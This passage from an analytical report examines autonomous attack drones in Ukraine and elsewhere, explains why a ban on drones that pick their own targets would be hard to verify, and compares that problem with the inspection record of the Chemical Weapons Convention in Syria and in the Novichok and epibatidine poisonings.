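Only the third makes it an autonomous weapon. The evidence for the first is good. Militarnyi's *Russian Forces Begin Using New Geran-5 Version With Autonomous Optical Navigation* (2026) reported the new version in September. Murdoch's *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (2026) reported Beskrestnov's warning in October that the drones carry stored images of the terrain.

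Most of the evidence for the third is testimony. In 24 Канал's *Орієнтуються без GPS і полюють на цивільних* (2026), the military analyst Oleh Katkov says the Geran-5 flies to an area, searches for objects that match a target database and attacks without an operator. He also says that Russia is training its software on buses and cars, and that this explains the hits near the opera house.

Two other explanations fit those hits at least as well. Ukrainian authorities said debris from drones they had shot down set cars alight in the same central district. Jamming may also have thrown some drones off course. Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, reports Beskrestnov's view that jammed drones now hit whatever is below them. According to *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial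 Times article, Beskrestnov also said that one program makes a jammed drone keep looking for its target until its fuel runs out, while another makes it strike anywhere.

A drone that keeps searching may be looking for one building, using a picture a planner loaded before launch, or for any power station or parked car. Software chose the target only in the second case, and investigators can't tell from a burnt-out car park which case it was. On the public evidence, the drones over Kyiv navigated for themselves, and some may have selected their own targets.

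### Larger swarms on test ranges

The United States has shown that large groups of small drones can fly together when nobody is trying to shoot them down. In October 2016, three Navy fighters released 103 Perdix drones over California. The drones, which were unarmed and had wingspans of about 30 cm, formed up and flew as a group. In a 2021 experiment for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one operator supervised 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones.

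Buying such drones in bulk for combat has proved harder. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles within two years. According to press reports at the deadline, hundreds had been delivered, and the Pentagon moved the work to a new group for autonomous warfare. The Pentagon used "autonomous" loosely, to include vehicles that steer themselves while a person approves each attack.

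The Drone Dominance programme, which followed, is less ambitious. It buys large numbers of cheap one-way attack drones of the kind that Ukrainian pilots fly by hand, which does not in itself create a swarm. Soldiers try out the drones in competitions before the Pentagon buys them. The original plan was to start with 30,000 drones at about $5,000 each and work up to 150,000 at about $2,300. After the second competition, in September 2026, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000.

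The Pentagon wants separate software, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, to coordinate the drones, and opened a $100 million prize contest for it in January 2026. A commander would give an order in ordinary language, and the software would turn it into instructions for many vehicles. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but people could disagree about how much judgement a one-sentence order to a hundred drones involves. The Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command is an organisational change and does not show that the technology works.

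China's public record also consists of tests and demonstrations. In work published in 2022, a team at Zhejiang University flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest with all their computing on board. The drones were unarmed, but they are the closest thing to a real micro-drone swarm. In January 2026 state television showed a system from the National University of Defense Technology, which also developed the robotic mosquito, and said that a single soldier could supervise more than 200 drones. The broadcast is good evidence of China's ambition, but it does little to show how well the system would perform under jamming.

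Israel may have been the first country to use a drone swarm in combat. New Scientist reported in 2021 that the Israeli army had used one in Gaza that May to find and attack militants. Israel has published little about who approved each strike. Britain has tested swarms but not used them in combat. Twenty drones flew together at a range in Cumbria in 2021, and in a 2023 joint trial with the United States and Australia, air and ground vehicles found and tracked targets as a group. British policy rules out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

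### Why combat swarms stay small

A hundred drones could fly together in 2016, but the attacks of 2025 used three at a time. Combat is harder mainly because the enemy interferes with radio and navigation, and because targets are hard to recognise.

**Radio congestion.** Swarmer's drones at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network. This happened because traffic can grow much faster than the number of drones. Suppose each drone reports its position ten times a second in 50-byte messages, which takes 4 kilobits per second. A hundred drones then produce 400 kilobits per second, which a modest radio network can handle. But in a spread-out swarm, drones have to pass on reports for neighbours that are out of range. If every drone repeats every report once, the load grows with the square of the number of drones, from about a quarter of a megabit per second for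 eight drones to 40 megabits for a hundred. Video needs far more capacity, at a couple of megabits per second for each camera even without relaying.

Engineers can reduce the communication load by having drones report only changes, or report only to their nearest neighbours, but each drone then knows less about the whole group.

**Jamming.** A jammer succeeds when its signal drowns out the one that the drone is trying to hear. In open air the ratio of the two is roughly

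J/S = (P_J / P_S) × (d_S / d_J)²

where P_J and P_S are the power of the jammer and of the friendly transmitter, and d_J and d_S are their distances from the receiving drone. Take a jammer 2 km away with 100 times the power of a drone's radio. Against an operator 10 km away who uses a similar radio, the jammer's signal is 2,500 times stronger, and the link fails. Against another drone 100 m away, it is only a quarter as strong, and the link survives.

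Cherevko reports that coordinating over short distances makes a swarm less vulnerable to jamming. The advantage shrinks as the swarm closes in on the jammer. In this example, the two signals are equally strong 1 km from the jammer, and defenders tend to put jammers next to likely targets. If Bondar's theory is right, the V2U avoids the problem by using cameras instead of radio, but the drones then have to stay in sight of one another.

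All this pushes armies towards autonomy, because an operator who has to approve each strike needs the link to the drone to work near the target, where it is most likely to fail.

Navigation without satellites has progressed fastest. American Tomahawk missiles were already matching camera images to stored pictures of the ground in the 1980s. Molfar Intelligence Institute compares the roughly 20 kg unit that does this in Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile with the new Susanin module, which uses a computer the size of a credit card. Katkov puts the module's weight at hundreds of grams, light enough for a Molniya drone but too heavy for a 70 g Black Hornet.

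Cameras still need light and recognisable ground. Kryzhanivska notes that Russia's jet drones are more efficient at night, and that analysts think Russia flew them by day to train and calibrate autonomous systems. The drones in a swarm also need consistent estimates of where things are. If two drones' position estimates differ by 100 m, they may count one truck as two.

A drone can fairly easily home in on a shape that a person has picked, but deciding for itself what to attack is much harder, partly because most things in view are not targets. Suppose one vehicle in twenty in an area is military, and the software detects 90 per cent of military vehicles but mistakes 5 per cent of civilian ones for military. Out of 1,000 vehicles, it would correctly pick 45 and wrongly pick about 48. Slightly more than half its attacks would be on civilian vehicles, even though the software looks 90 or 95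 per cent accurate in a test.

Defense One reports that one lesson of a US Army exercise in Indiana was that drones perform better when they get more sensor data from other drones, satellites and soldiers. But this data has to travel by radio, so sharing more of it to improve recognition makes the congestion worse.

This is less of an obstacle for an army that cares less about whom it hits, so such an army can field autonomous weapons sooner. Fink won't let Swarmer's software decide what is a valid target. But Molfar Intelligence Institute argues that an attacker with enough cheap weapons could tolerate a 25 per cent error rate, and Bondar says that Russia has kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties.

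### Numbers and prices

| Drone | Reported unit cost | Reported numbers | Who picks the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary four-rotor attack drone in Ukraine | About $500 | Millions, on both sides | An operator |
| Drones with Swarmer software | More than ordinary drones | Usually three per attack, up to eight | Probably an operator |
| Molniya | $300 at first; about $5,000 with better optics and a satellite link | About 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025 | An operator; software in some reports since July 2026 |
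| Lancet | About $50,000 | About 400 launches in September 2025 | An operator |
| V2U | Unknown | Groups of six or seven | Probably software |
| US Drone Dominance drones | About $5,000, with a goal of $2,300 | About 60,000 planned after the second competition | An operator |

The two Russian launch figures, which Bondar takes from a Russian news site, show why cheap drones are displacing more expensive ones. The Lancets launched in a month cost about $20 million. More than five times as many Molniyas would have cost $11 million even at $5,000 each, and the basic Molniya costs far less than $5,000.

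Autonomy adds little to these prices. Kryzhanivska puts the computer in Russia's autonomous systems at about $100, although Molfar Intelligence Institute says that classifying targets requires a more expensive module, such as the Jetson Orin. The parts are ordinary commercial products. Bondar traced 705 AI-related components in Russian drones and found that American companies had supplied 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory chips among them, despite sanctions.

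At $100 each, computers for a million drones would cost $100 million, a fifth of the price of the drones themselves. Counts of launches and purchases help in estimating how many airframes a state has, but are almost useless for estimating how many carry software that chooses its own targets.

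## Why are these weapons hard to verify?

Small autonomous drones are hard to verify for two independent reasons. They are small, cheap and numerous, so inspectors can't count them all. Their autonomy also lies in software, so inspectors can't tell which of the drones they do count are forbidden. The second problem is the harder one for a ban on autonomous weapons.

### Counting

Small size matters mainly because it makes the drones easy to store. A 40-foot shipping container holds about 67 cubic metres. If each attack drone comes in a box 40 cm square and 15 cm deep, about 2,800 fit in a container, or perhaps 2,000 allowing for wasted space. At 2,000 per container, a hundred thousand drones would fit in fifty containers, which would attract no attention in a port or freight yard.

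Limits on battleships, by contrast, were easy to verify. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that none were needed. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work.

A ban can be verifiable even when the weapons are small enough to hide. The medium-range missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union banned in 1987 travelled on mobile launchers, which could move at night and evade satellites. The two governments made up for this with inspections. But those missiles were expensive and came from a handful of factories, whereas Russia and Ukraine build small drones by the million.

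Drone stocks also change constantly. A tank may stay at the same base for decades, but a one-way attack drone is gone after its first mission. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, observes that Russia and Ukraine need so many drones because they lose so many. A state at war could hide a crate of drones and record them as lost in action, and inspectors would have no way to disprove the record.

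Civilian supply chains make drone production harder to monitor. Attack drones use the same frames, motors, batteries and cameras as drones made for farmers and photographers. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporting states, sets its limits at a range of 300 km and a payload of 500 kg, and in 2012 it covered only 7 per cent of drone systems.

Inspectors faced mixed production after the First World War, when the Allies had to check about 7,000 German factories and told their inspectors to separate general machinery from machinery meant for making arms. Coe and Vaynman report that British and French officials thought this supervision worked. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) cites the historian Richard Shuster, who found that inspectors struggled because many machines could serve either purpose. Both accounts may be right. The victors could send inspectors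 into a defeated country's factories for years, which no state would accept in a treaty between equals.

Small drones also have many possible makers. Paterson and Khalil (2026), in *The ungoverned sky*, describe how the Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham set up its own drone production with 3D printers, and how the Chin National Army in Myanmar adds anti-jamming equipment to drones bought off the shelf. Small producers like these matter a great deal for terrorism but less for a treaty between states. An army that wants hundreds of thousands of drones can't rely on small workshops, and Kallenborn, in *Swarming Drones*, notes that swarms require a strong industrial base. Spies could probably find large drone factories, but the factories would be legal, since a ban on autonomous weapons would still allow civilian and remotely operated drones.

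### Classifying

Suppose two drones from the same production line have the same camera, computer and radio. When they find a vehicle, one waits for its operator to confirm the attack and the other attacks without confirmation. Kallenborn writes that autonomy might be "just a setting" on a weapon that is otherwise remotely operated. An inspector with complete access to the drone and its source code might find the setting but, as Altmann warned, the owner could change it after the inspector left.

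Inspectors have told identical-looking weapons apart when the difference was physical. The 1987 INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how inspectors used radiation detectors to distinguish the two missiles by the neutrons from their warheads, and argue that AI has no equivalent test.

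Predicting whether an AI system will do harm is harder than determining whether a drone waits for permission. Engineers could design a decent test for whether a drone waits, but it would only show what software was on the drone that day, whereas the neutron test revealed something that the Soviet army could not change overnight.

Legal drones would also contain most of the forbidden software, since many remotely operated drones already home in on their targets. Finding recognition software on a drone is therefore weak evidence that the drone is illegal, and removing the need for an operator's approval may take only a small change to the code.

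### If drones were as big as tanks

Small attack drones are hard to count because a state could hide a thousand of them in a freight yard. If the smallest useful one weighed 40 tonnes, satellites could find the bases and inspectors could count the drones, so states could verify a cap on the total about as well as they once verified the cap on tanks in Europe. But they still could not verify a ban on autonomous drones, because any drone in the count might have the forbidden software. The American Predator has a wingspan of about 15 metres, yet its shape does not show whether a person or software picks its targets.

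If drones needed a special part to be autonomous, and that part showed up on an X-ray, inspectors could identify the autonomous ones among the drones a state handed over. They still could not find crates of drones that the state had kept back, because small drones are easy to hide.

The size and number of small drones are the main obstacles to verifying a limit on how many a state has, while software is the main obstacle to verifying a ban on autonomous ones. A cap on all small attack drones would avoid the software problem, but it would also restrict the remotely operated drones that armies now depend on, which is a lot to ask of a state willing to give up only autonomy.

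### What sampling can show

Inspectors who open a shed full of tanks know what they are looking at, but inspectors who open a drone may not. Let *f* be the share of declared drones that break the rules, and *d* the chance that inspecting a forbidden drone reveals the violation. If inspectors pick *n* drones at random from a large stock, the chance that they find at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ

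Suppose one declared drone in a hundred breaks the rules and inspectors check 100 drones. If they always recognise a violation (*d* = 1), they have a 63 per cent chance of finding one. If they recognise only one violation in twenty (*d* = 0.05), the chance falls to about 5 per cent. To reach a 95 per cent chance, they would have to check about 300 drones in the first case and 6,000 in the second.

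False alarms would make the larger sample almost useless. If the test wrongly flags one legal drone in a hundred, checking 6,000 drones would produce about three correct accusations and sixty false ones. The accused state could cite the false accusations as grounds for denying them all.

Even this is optimistic, because the formula treats each inspection as an independent chance of success. A trick that hides the software from the inspectors' test on one drone will probably hide it on all of them. If crews load legal software the night before a visit, *d* is zero and no sample is large enough.

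Inspectors who sample declared drones also learn nothing about undeclared ones. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how early nuclear safeguards concentrated on the sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Governments then strengthened the system, partly by making it easier for inspectors to visit suspicious sites identified by intelligence agencies, and Baker finds no known major failure of the stronger version. But a secret enrichment plant is a large, unusual building full of specialised equipment, so an intelligence agency is much more likely to notice it than a few containers of quadcopters.

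### Why states refuse closer inspection

Inspectors could verify compliance better if they could go anywhere, at any time, and read all the software. States seldom agree to this because of what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency–security trade-off. An inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but it may also reveal secrets that would help a rival defeat that state.

Their model has two states, one that could secretly arm and one that watches it. A deal without inspections can hold if

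δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the deal creates, which the cheat would lose if caught, *G* is what the cheat gains from having the weapon, *k* is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the future slightly. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

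Most of these terms count against a deal on small autonomous drones. Loading new software is quick and cheap, so λ is high and *k* is low, and an outsider has little chance of noticing, so τ is low too. The model also assumes that everyone learns immediately when an attempt succeeds. That is reasonable for a battleship, but a state could keep autonomous software secret until using it, which would remove much of the expected loss. *G* is the one term that might favour a deal, because a state that already has good remotely operated drones may gain little from a few autonomous ones.

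If outside monitoring is too weak, the state can let inspectors in, which raises τ. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed no other secrets, some level of access would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This result assumes that unlimited access would make detection certain, which is believable for a nuclear programme but doubtful for software that a crew can install in minutes.

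In practice, inspections reveal other secrets. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The office that had hidden those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Even a genuine search for weapons in that office would have shown the United States how to target him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections partly because they would show how few military supplies it had, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

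An inspector who read a drone's software could learn how it resists jamming and what kinds of camouflage fool it. That information would be useful against every drone of the same type, including the legal ones, so even a state that was keeping its promise would have good reason to refuse the inspection.

Negotiators have sometimes found ways around the trade-off. In the talks on medium-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its factories. The final treaty gave inspectors more limited access. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the design of the legal ones. A similar device for drones would have to confirm that the software waited for an operator without revealing anything else about the software. It would also have to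 keep working after the drone left the factory.

Other writers think monitoring is a secondary problem. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because Russia and China want to overturn the existing order and the United States wants to preserve it. This is too strong, since the United States and the Soviet Union had opposing aims in 1987 and still banned a whole class of missiles. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more modestly that both sides must be open to a deal before its enforcement matters. That is right, so better monitoring would make a drone treaty possible, but not likely.

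### Two scales for comparing technologies

Vaynman and Volpe build on the same trade-off to explain why states have managed to control some technologies and not others. They place 24 military technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how many other secrets an inspection might expose. Some of the technologies moved along these scales as they developed.

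| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian versions** | Long-range missiles since 1970: several treaties | Warships, tanks and combat aircraft: treaties that relied on intelligence or limited inspections |
| **Hard to tell from civilian versions** | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspections | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: almost no new treaties |

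Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that inspectors need to examine closely and that states have the most to lose by letting them examine. Nuclear technology also needs close inspection, because its military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, but a visit to a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so states have let inspectors in.

From 1982 to 2006, military drones were expensive and looked unlike anything in civilian use, and in 1987 exporting states agreed to restrict sales of the larger ones. Vaynman and Volpe date drones' entry into the dead zone to 2006, when the US aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence. By their count, it had issued more than 1.1 million by 2019.

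Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by a technology's appearance, development, deployment and speed of conversion. Small attack drones are hard to tell from civilian ones by all four measures. They look like hobby drones, use the same parts, fly similar patrols, and can become weapons when someone ties on an explosive charge. Integration is high because drones are cheap and both soldiers and civilians use them for many jobs. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of inspectors visiting a civilian factory to check that it is not secretly making armed drones. The visit would show a rival which factories to bomb in a war, and might give away a valuable battery design.

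This classification is persuasive for small drones, but the general theory rests on few cases. Only five technologies fell in the dead zone, and Vaynman and Volpe did the scoring themselves, knowing which negotiations had failed. They also treat drones as one category, though they acknowledge that some advanced models are still plainly military.

Vaynman and Volpe's scale probably understates how hard it would be to verify a ban on autonomous weapons. It measures how easily an inspector can tell a weapon from a civilian product, but inspectors would also have to work out which military drones could choose their own targets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies like these, states might do better to regulate behaviour, even though violations would come to light only after the damage was done.

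### How much cheating would matter?

Nitze's standard allows inspectors to miss violations that are too small to matter, but even a few hidden nuclear bombs would matter. Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a secret arsenal changes the balance of power more when the other side has none. This reasoning applies less well to drones, since a hundred autonomous quadcopters would hardly change the balance between two large armies.

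Zachary Kallenborn's *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020) argues that a large enough swarm belongs in the same category as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but only if it is both armed and fully autonomous. He reasons that such a swarm can grow until it exceeds any threshold for mass casualties, and gives the example of 10,000 drones carrying large bombs and missiles. He also argues that it would kill indiscriminately, because recognition software cannot reliably tell a rifle from a rake, or a soldier from a farmer with a gun. START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, a notice for one of his talks, compares swarms with chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and possibly small nuclear weapons.

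Kallenborn concedes that swarms are less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction and kill with ordinary bullets and explosives. He also concedes that defenders can see them coming and have many ways to stop them. One inventory he cites listed 537 anti-drone systems on the market. He therefore thinks swarms would make a poor deterrent compared with nuclear weapons.

His argument from scale is also too broad. Ten thousand manned bombers would pass any casualty threshold, but nobody calls a bomber a weapon of mass destruction for that reason. The argument about indiscriminate killing is better, but it depends on the quality of the software. A swarm that learned to recognise soldiers reliably would be just as deadly, but it would no longer count as indiscriminate.

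The term "weapon of mass destruction" is vague. Kallenborn cites a study that found 20 definitions in use within the US government alone, and his article for the Modern War Institute acknowledges critics who think the term invites political abuse. Opinio Juris' *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) argues more cautiously that swarms could have a comparable impact. Applying the term to small drones would have little legal effect, because the treaties Kallenborn points to ban such weapons from the seabed and space, where quadcopters can't fly.

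For a treaty, the number of drones matters more than what they are called. If three quarters of them failed to reach a target and each of the rest killed one person, a hidden stock of 10,000 would kill 2,500 people. That stock would fit in about five shipping containers. Matching the roughly 90,000 deaths from chemical weapons in the First World War would take 360,000 drones and 180 containers. Both assumptions are guesses, and the true toll would depend on the defences and whether the victims were in a crowd or in trenches. But inspectors would have little chance of finding five containers, which would be enough for a terrible attack on a city.

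Ten thousand drones would matter less against an army, because that is under one per cent of what Russia or Ukraine has fielded. A much smaller number could still matter against a single valuable target. Kallenborn cites a simulation in which eight drones, half bought off the shelf, overwhelmed an American destroyer's defences and hit it about four times, though jamming greatly reduced the number of hits.

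Drones flown by hand could also do much of this damage, and a ban on autonomous weapons would leave them legal. A state that broke the ban would mainly gain the advantage Russell described, which is that the number of pilots no longer limits the size of an attack. Suppose a state has 500,000 legal drones and 5,000 trained operators who can each fly one at a time. It can attack with 5,000 drones at once. If it loads software that lets the drones pick their own targets, it can attack with as many as its crews can launch.

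Such a state could break the agreement without a hidden stock, by loading new software onto drones that inspectors had counted in declared depots. If the drones already had suitable computers, the breakout might take days or even hours, leaving rivals little time to respond.

A sensible army would not rely on untested software. Kallenborn (2025) points out that any autonomous weapon has to fit into an army's training, organisation and doctrine. That work takes months and involves many people, so a rival's spies may be more likely to notice the preparations than to detect the software. But a state that has used autonomous drones in combat, as Russia probably has with the V2U, has already done much of this work.

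## What does the chemical weapons treaty teach?

The same kinds of factory that make pesticides, plastics and medicines can also make chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has nevertheless banned these weapons since 1997, and its 193 members accept regular inspections by the Hague-based Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Inspectors have watched states destroy tens of thousands of tonnes of declared weapons. They have had much less success with undeclared weapons. Syria's government hid weapons from them, and they got proper access only after it fell.

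### A ban on purposes

Dauris (2018), in *It's time to reaffirm that chemical weapons must be a horror*, quotes the treaty's central promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Defining a chemical weapon is the hard part, because a fixed list of poisons would omit any invented later and include chemicals that industry needs by the tonne.

The treaty deals with this through a general-purpose criterion, a rule that bans all uses of a material except listed peaceful ones. Any toxic chemical, or ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against poison gas, and policing. A waterworks can therefore keep tonnes of chlorine, but a cylinder of chlorine becomes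 a chemical weapon when a helicopter crew drops it on a village. Police may use the tear gas CS on rioters, but an army may not use it as a method of warfare.

The criterion mattered again in February 2026, when five European governments announced that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine. This toxin comes from a South American frog, and chemists have made it in laboratories since the 1990s, when they hoped to turn it into a painkiller. It is not on any of the treaty's lists. Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, replied in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that any toxic chemical, natural or synthetic, counts as a weapon if someone uses it to kill or harm through its toxicity.

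A drone treaty could borrow the general-purpose criterion by banning any use of a drone to select and attack people without a human decision. The ban would not go out of date, because it would apply whatever the model or software. But the criterion only defines what is illegal, and inspectors also need to know where to look. With chemicals, quantity is a clue, because a state that holds a hundred tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient and has no industry that uses it will struggle to explain the stockpile. The number of drones is not a similar clue, because a state with a million attack drones can say that pilots fly them all.

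### Lists, declarations and visits

The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that give inspectors a starting point. Members declare the plants that make or handle listed chemicals above certain amounts, along with large plants that make other organic chemicals and might be able to switch to making listed ones.

| Category | What it covers | Examples | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
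| Schedule 1 | Weapons agents with almost no other use | Sarin, VX, ricin | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with modest civilian uses | Ingredients of some inks and flame retardants | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, chloropicrin | 10 |
| Other plants | Unlisted organic chemicals in large amounts | Solvents, additives | 130 |

The 200 visits took place in 39 countries. Inspectors compare the plant and its records with the declaration, and sometimes take samples. Members have declared roughly 4,000 plants in the last category. At 130 visits a year, each plant would have about a 3 per cent chance of a visit in any given year, so the system is better at making large-scale cheating risky than at catching a single cheating plant.

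Companies accept inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because the treaty protects their trade secrets, and armies accept them because rivals learn almost nothing of military use from touring a pesticide plant. Rivals would learn more from touring a drone factory.

The OPCW's annual budget is over €80 million. It plans 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, though Arias warned in March that rising travel costs and worsening security might prevent it from completing the 2026 programme. Late payments from members had already forced it to draw €3 million from its reserves in 2025.

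Destroying the old stockpiles took far more work. A state first declared what it had, and inspectors checked the weapons against the declaration, sealed the stores and stayed to watch as plants burned or neutralised the agents. India's treaty office, NACWC, puts the total at 70,493 tonnes of the most dangerous category and 1,811 tonnes of less lethal weapons, and counts 2,053 inspections at destruction sites. Fourteen states also declared 97 production facilities, then destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use. The United States finished destroying the last large declared stockpile in July 2023. Japan is still digging up and destroying shells that its army abandoned in China during the Second World War, and by January 2026 it had dealt with 149,378 of the 174,417 declared.

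All of this depends on honest declarations. To catch what states don't declare honestly, the treaty provides for challenge inspections, which the suspected state has no right to refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council, taken within twelve hours, can stop one. The suspected state may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter. It can also wait up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country before letting them into the site, while they watch the exits. That delay is tolerable when the evidence is a production line or a lorryload of shells. But drone crews could change their software many times in 108 hours without moving anything past the inspectors at the exits.

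No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, probably for political reasons. A government that makes an accusation and finds nothing embarrasses itself, clears the suspect's name, and can expect an inspection in return. Its evidence may also come from spies it does not want to expose. The procedure could still deter cheating without being used, though it did not deter Syria.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

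In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, Russia helped broker a deal, and within weeks Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by June 2014 ships had carried the last of them abroad for destruction, the first time a country had disarmed under a treaty in the middle of a civil war.

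Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete. OPCW specialists compared it with samples, documents and interviews, and since 2014 they have identified 26 discrepancies. By March 2026 they had resolved seven. The OPCW warns that the other 19 involve large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared, or whose fate nobody has verified.

The attacks continued. Sarin killed about 90 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and government helicopters dropped chlorine on opposition-held areas over several years. Routine inspections could have done little about the chlorine, because it is on none of the treaty's schedules and Syria needed it to treat drinking water.

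Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor let the inspectors in. Between March 2025 and March 2026 they visited 20 of the more than 100 locations that may have been involved in the old programme, interviewed former weapons experts and collected about 6,000 documents. The new authorities also handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages. A sample from one undeclared site, taken in August 2025, contained a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products.

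Evidence can disappear even when a government cooperates. In August 2025, experts from the Assad era told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The inspectors asked the authorities to leave the cylinders in place, then waited five months for the area to be safe enough to visit. When they arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were. A day later, they said a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them in December. The inspectors went to the scrapyard and found parts that may have come from the cylinders.

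In March a diplomat told the Security Council that fighting in the region had put further visits on hold (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). The searches resumed in May and soon turned up dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets (AFP, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). In July the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, five years after suspending them (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). By September Syria had destroyed 42 bombs while inspectors watched, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

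Verification in Syria therefore partly worked. Inspectors could tell within a year or so that the government's account was wrong, because it did not match the chemistry or the paperwork. They could not find the missing weapons while the people who knew where to look were still afraid of Assad. The early doubts were useful by Nitze's standard, which requires a warning in time to respond, but they did not prevent the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun.

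### The poisonings in Salisbury and Siberia

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed with his daughter Yulia on a bench in Salisbury. Somebody had put a nerve agent from the Novichok family on his front door handle. That summer a man in nearby Amesbury found a perfume bottle containing the same agent and gave it to his partner, Dawn Sturgess, who died.

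Novichok nerve agents came from a Soviet programme that Russia never declared. Less than six months before the 2018 Salisbury attack, the OPCW had confirmed that Russia had finished destroying its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes. The confirmation was accurate, but it covered only what Russia had declared. The attackers needed less nerve agent than a perfume bottle holds, and no inspectorate could find so small an amount in a country the size of Russia.

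British scientists identified the agent, and Britain then asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit. On these visits, OPCW staff collect samples or take charge of those the host has collected, and have at least two independent laboratories analyse them. The laboratories confirmed which agent was used, but the evidence against the suspects came from ordinary police work, including airport records and street camera footage. British prosecutors charged three men whom the police identified as Russian military intelligence officers. Russia denies any involvement.

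Navalny fell ill in August 2020 on a flight from Siberia and was flown to Berlin in a coma two days later. A German military laboratory found a Novichok agent in his samples, and laboratories in France and Sweden confirmed this. Germany asked the OPCW for help, and the OPCW's *Technical Assistance Visit* lists the case alongside Salisbury and Amesbury. The OPCW confirmed a nerve agent similar to the Novichoks that members had voted to add to Schedule 1 in 2019. This agent was not on the list, but its use was still banned under the general-purpose criterion.

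Investigators could prove the poisoning only because Navalny left Russia alive. Doctors at his first hospital, in Omsk, said they had found no trace of poison. The epibatidine finding in 2026 also depended on laboratories outside Russia analysing samples from his body. Laboratory analysis can be very reliable, but only if the samples reach a laboratory, which the government under suspicion would prefer to prevent.

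### How the OPCW came to name attackers

The OPCW's fact-finding mission in Syria, which began work in 2014, was assigned to establish whether chemicals had been used as weapons, but not who had used them. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint UN–OPCW team to identify those responsible. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including Khan Shaykhun, and Islamic State for others. In November 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, which ended its work.

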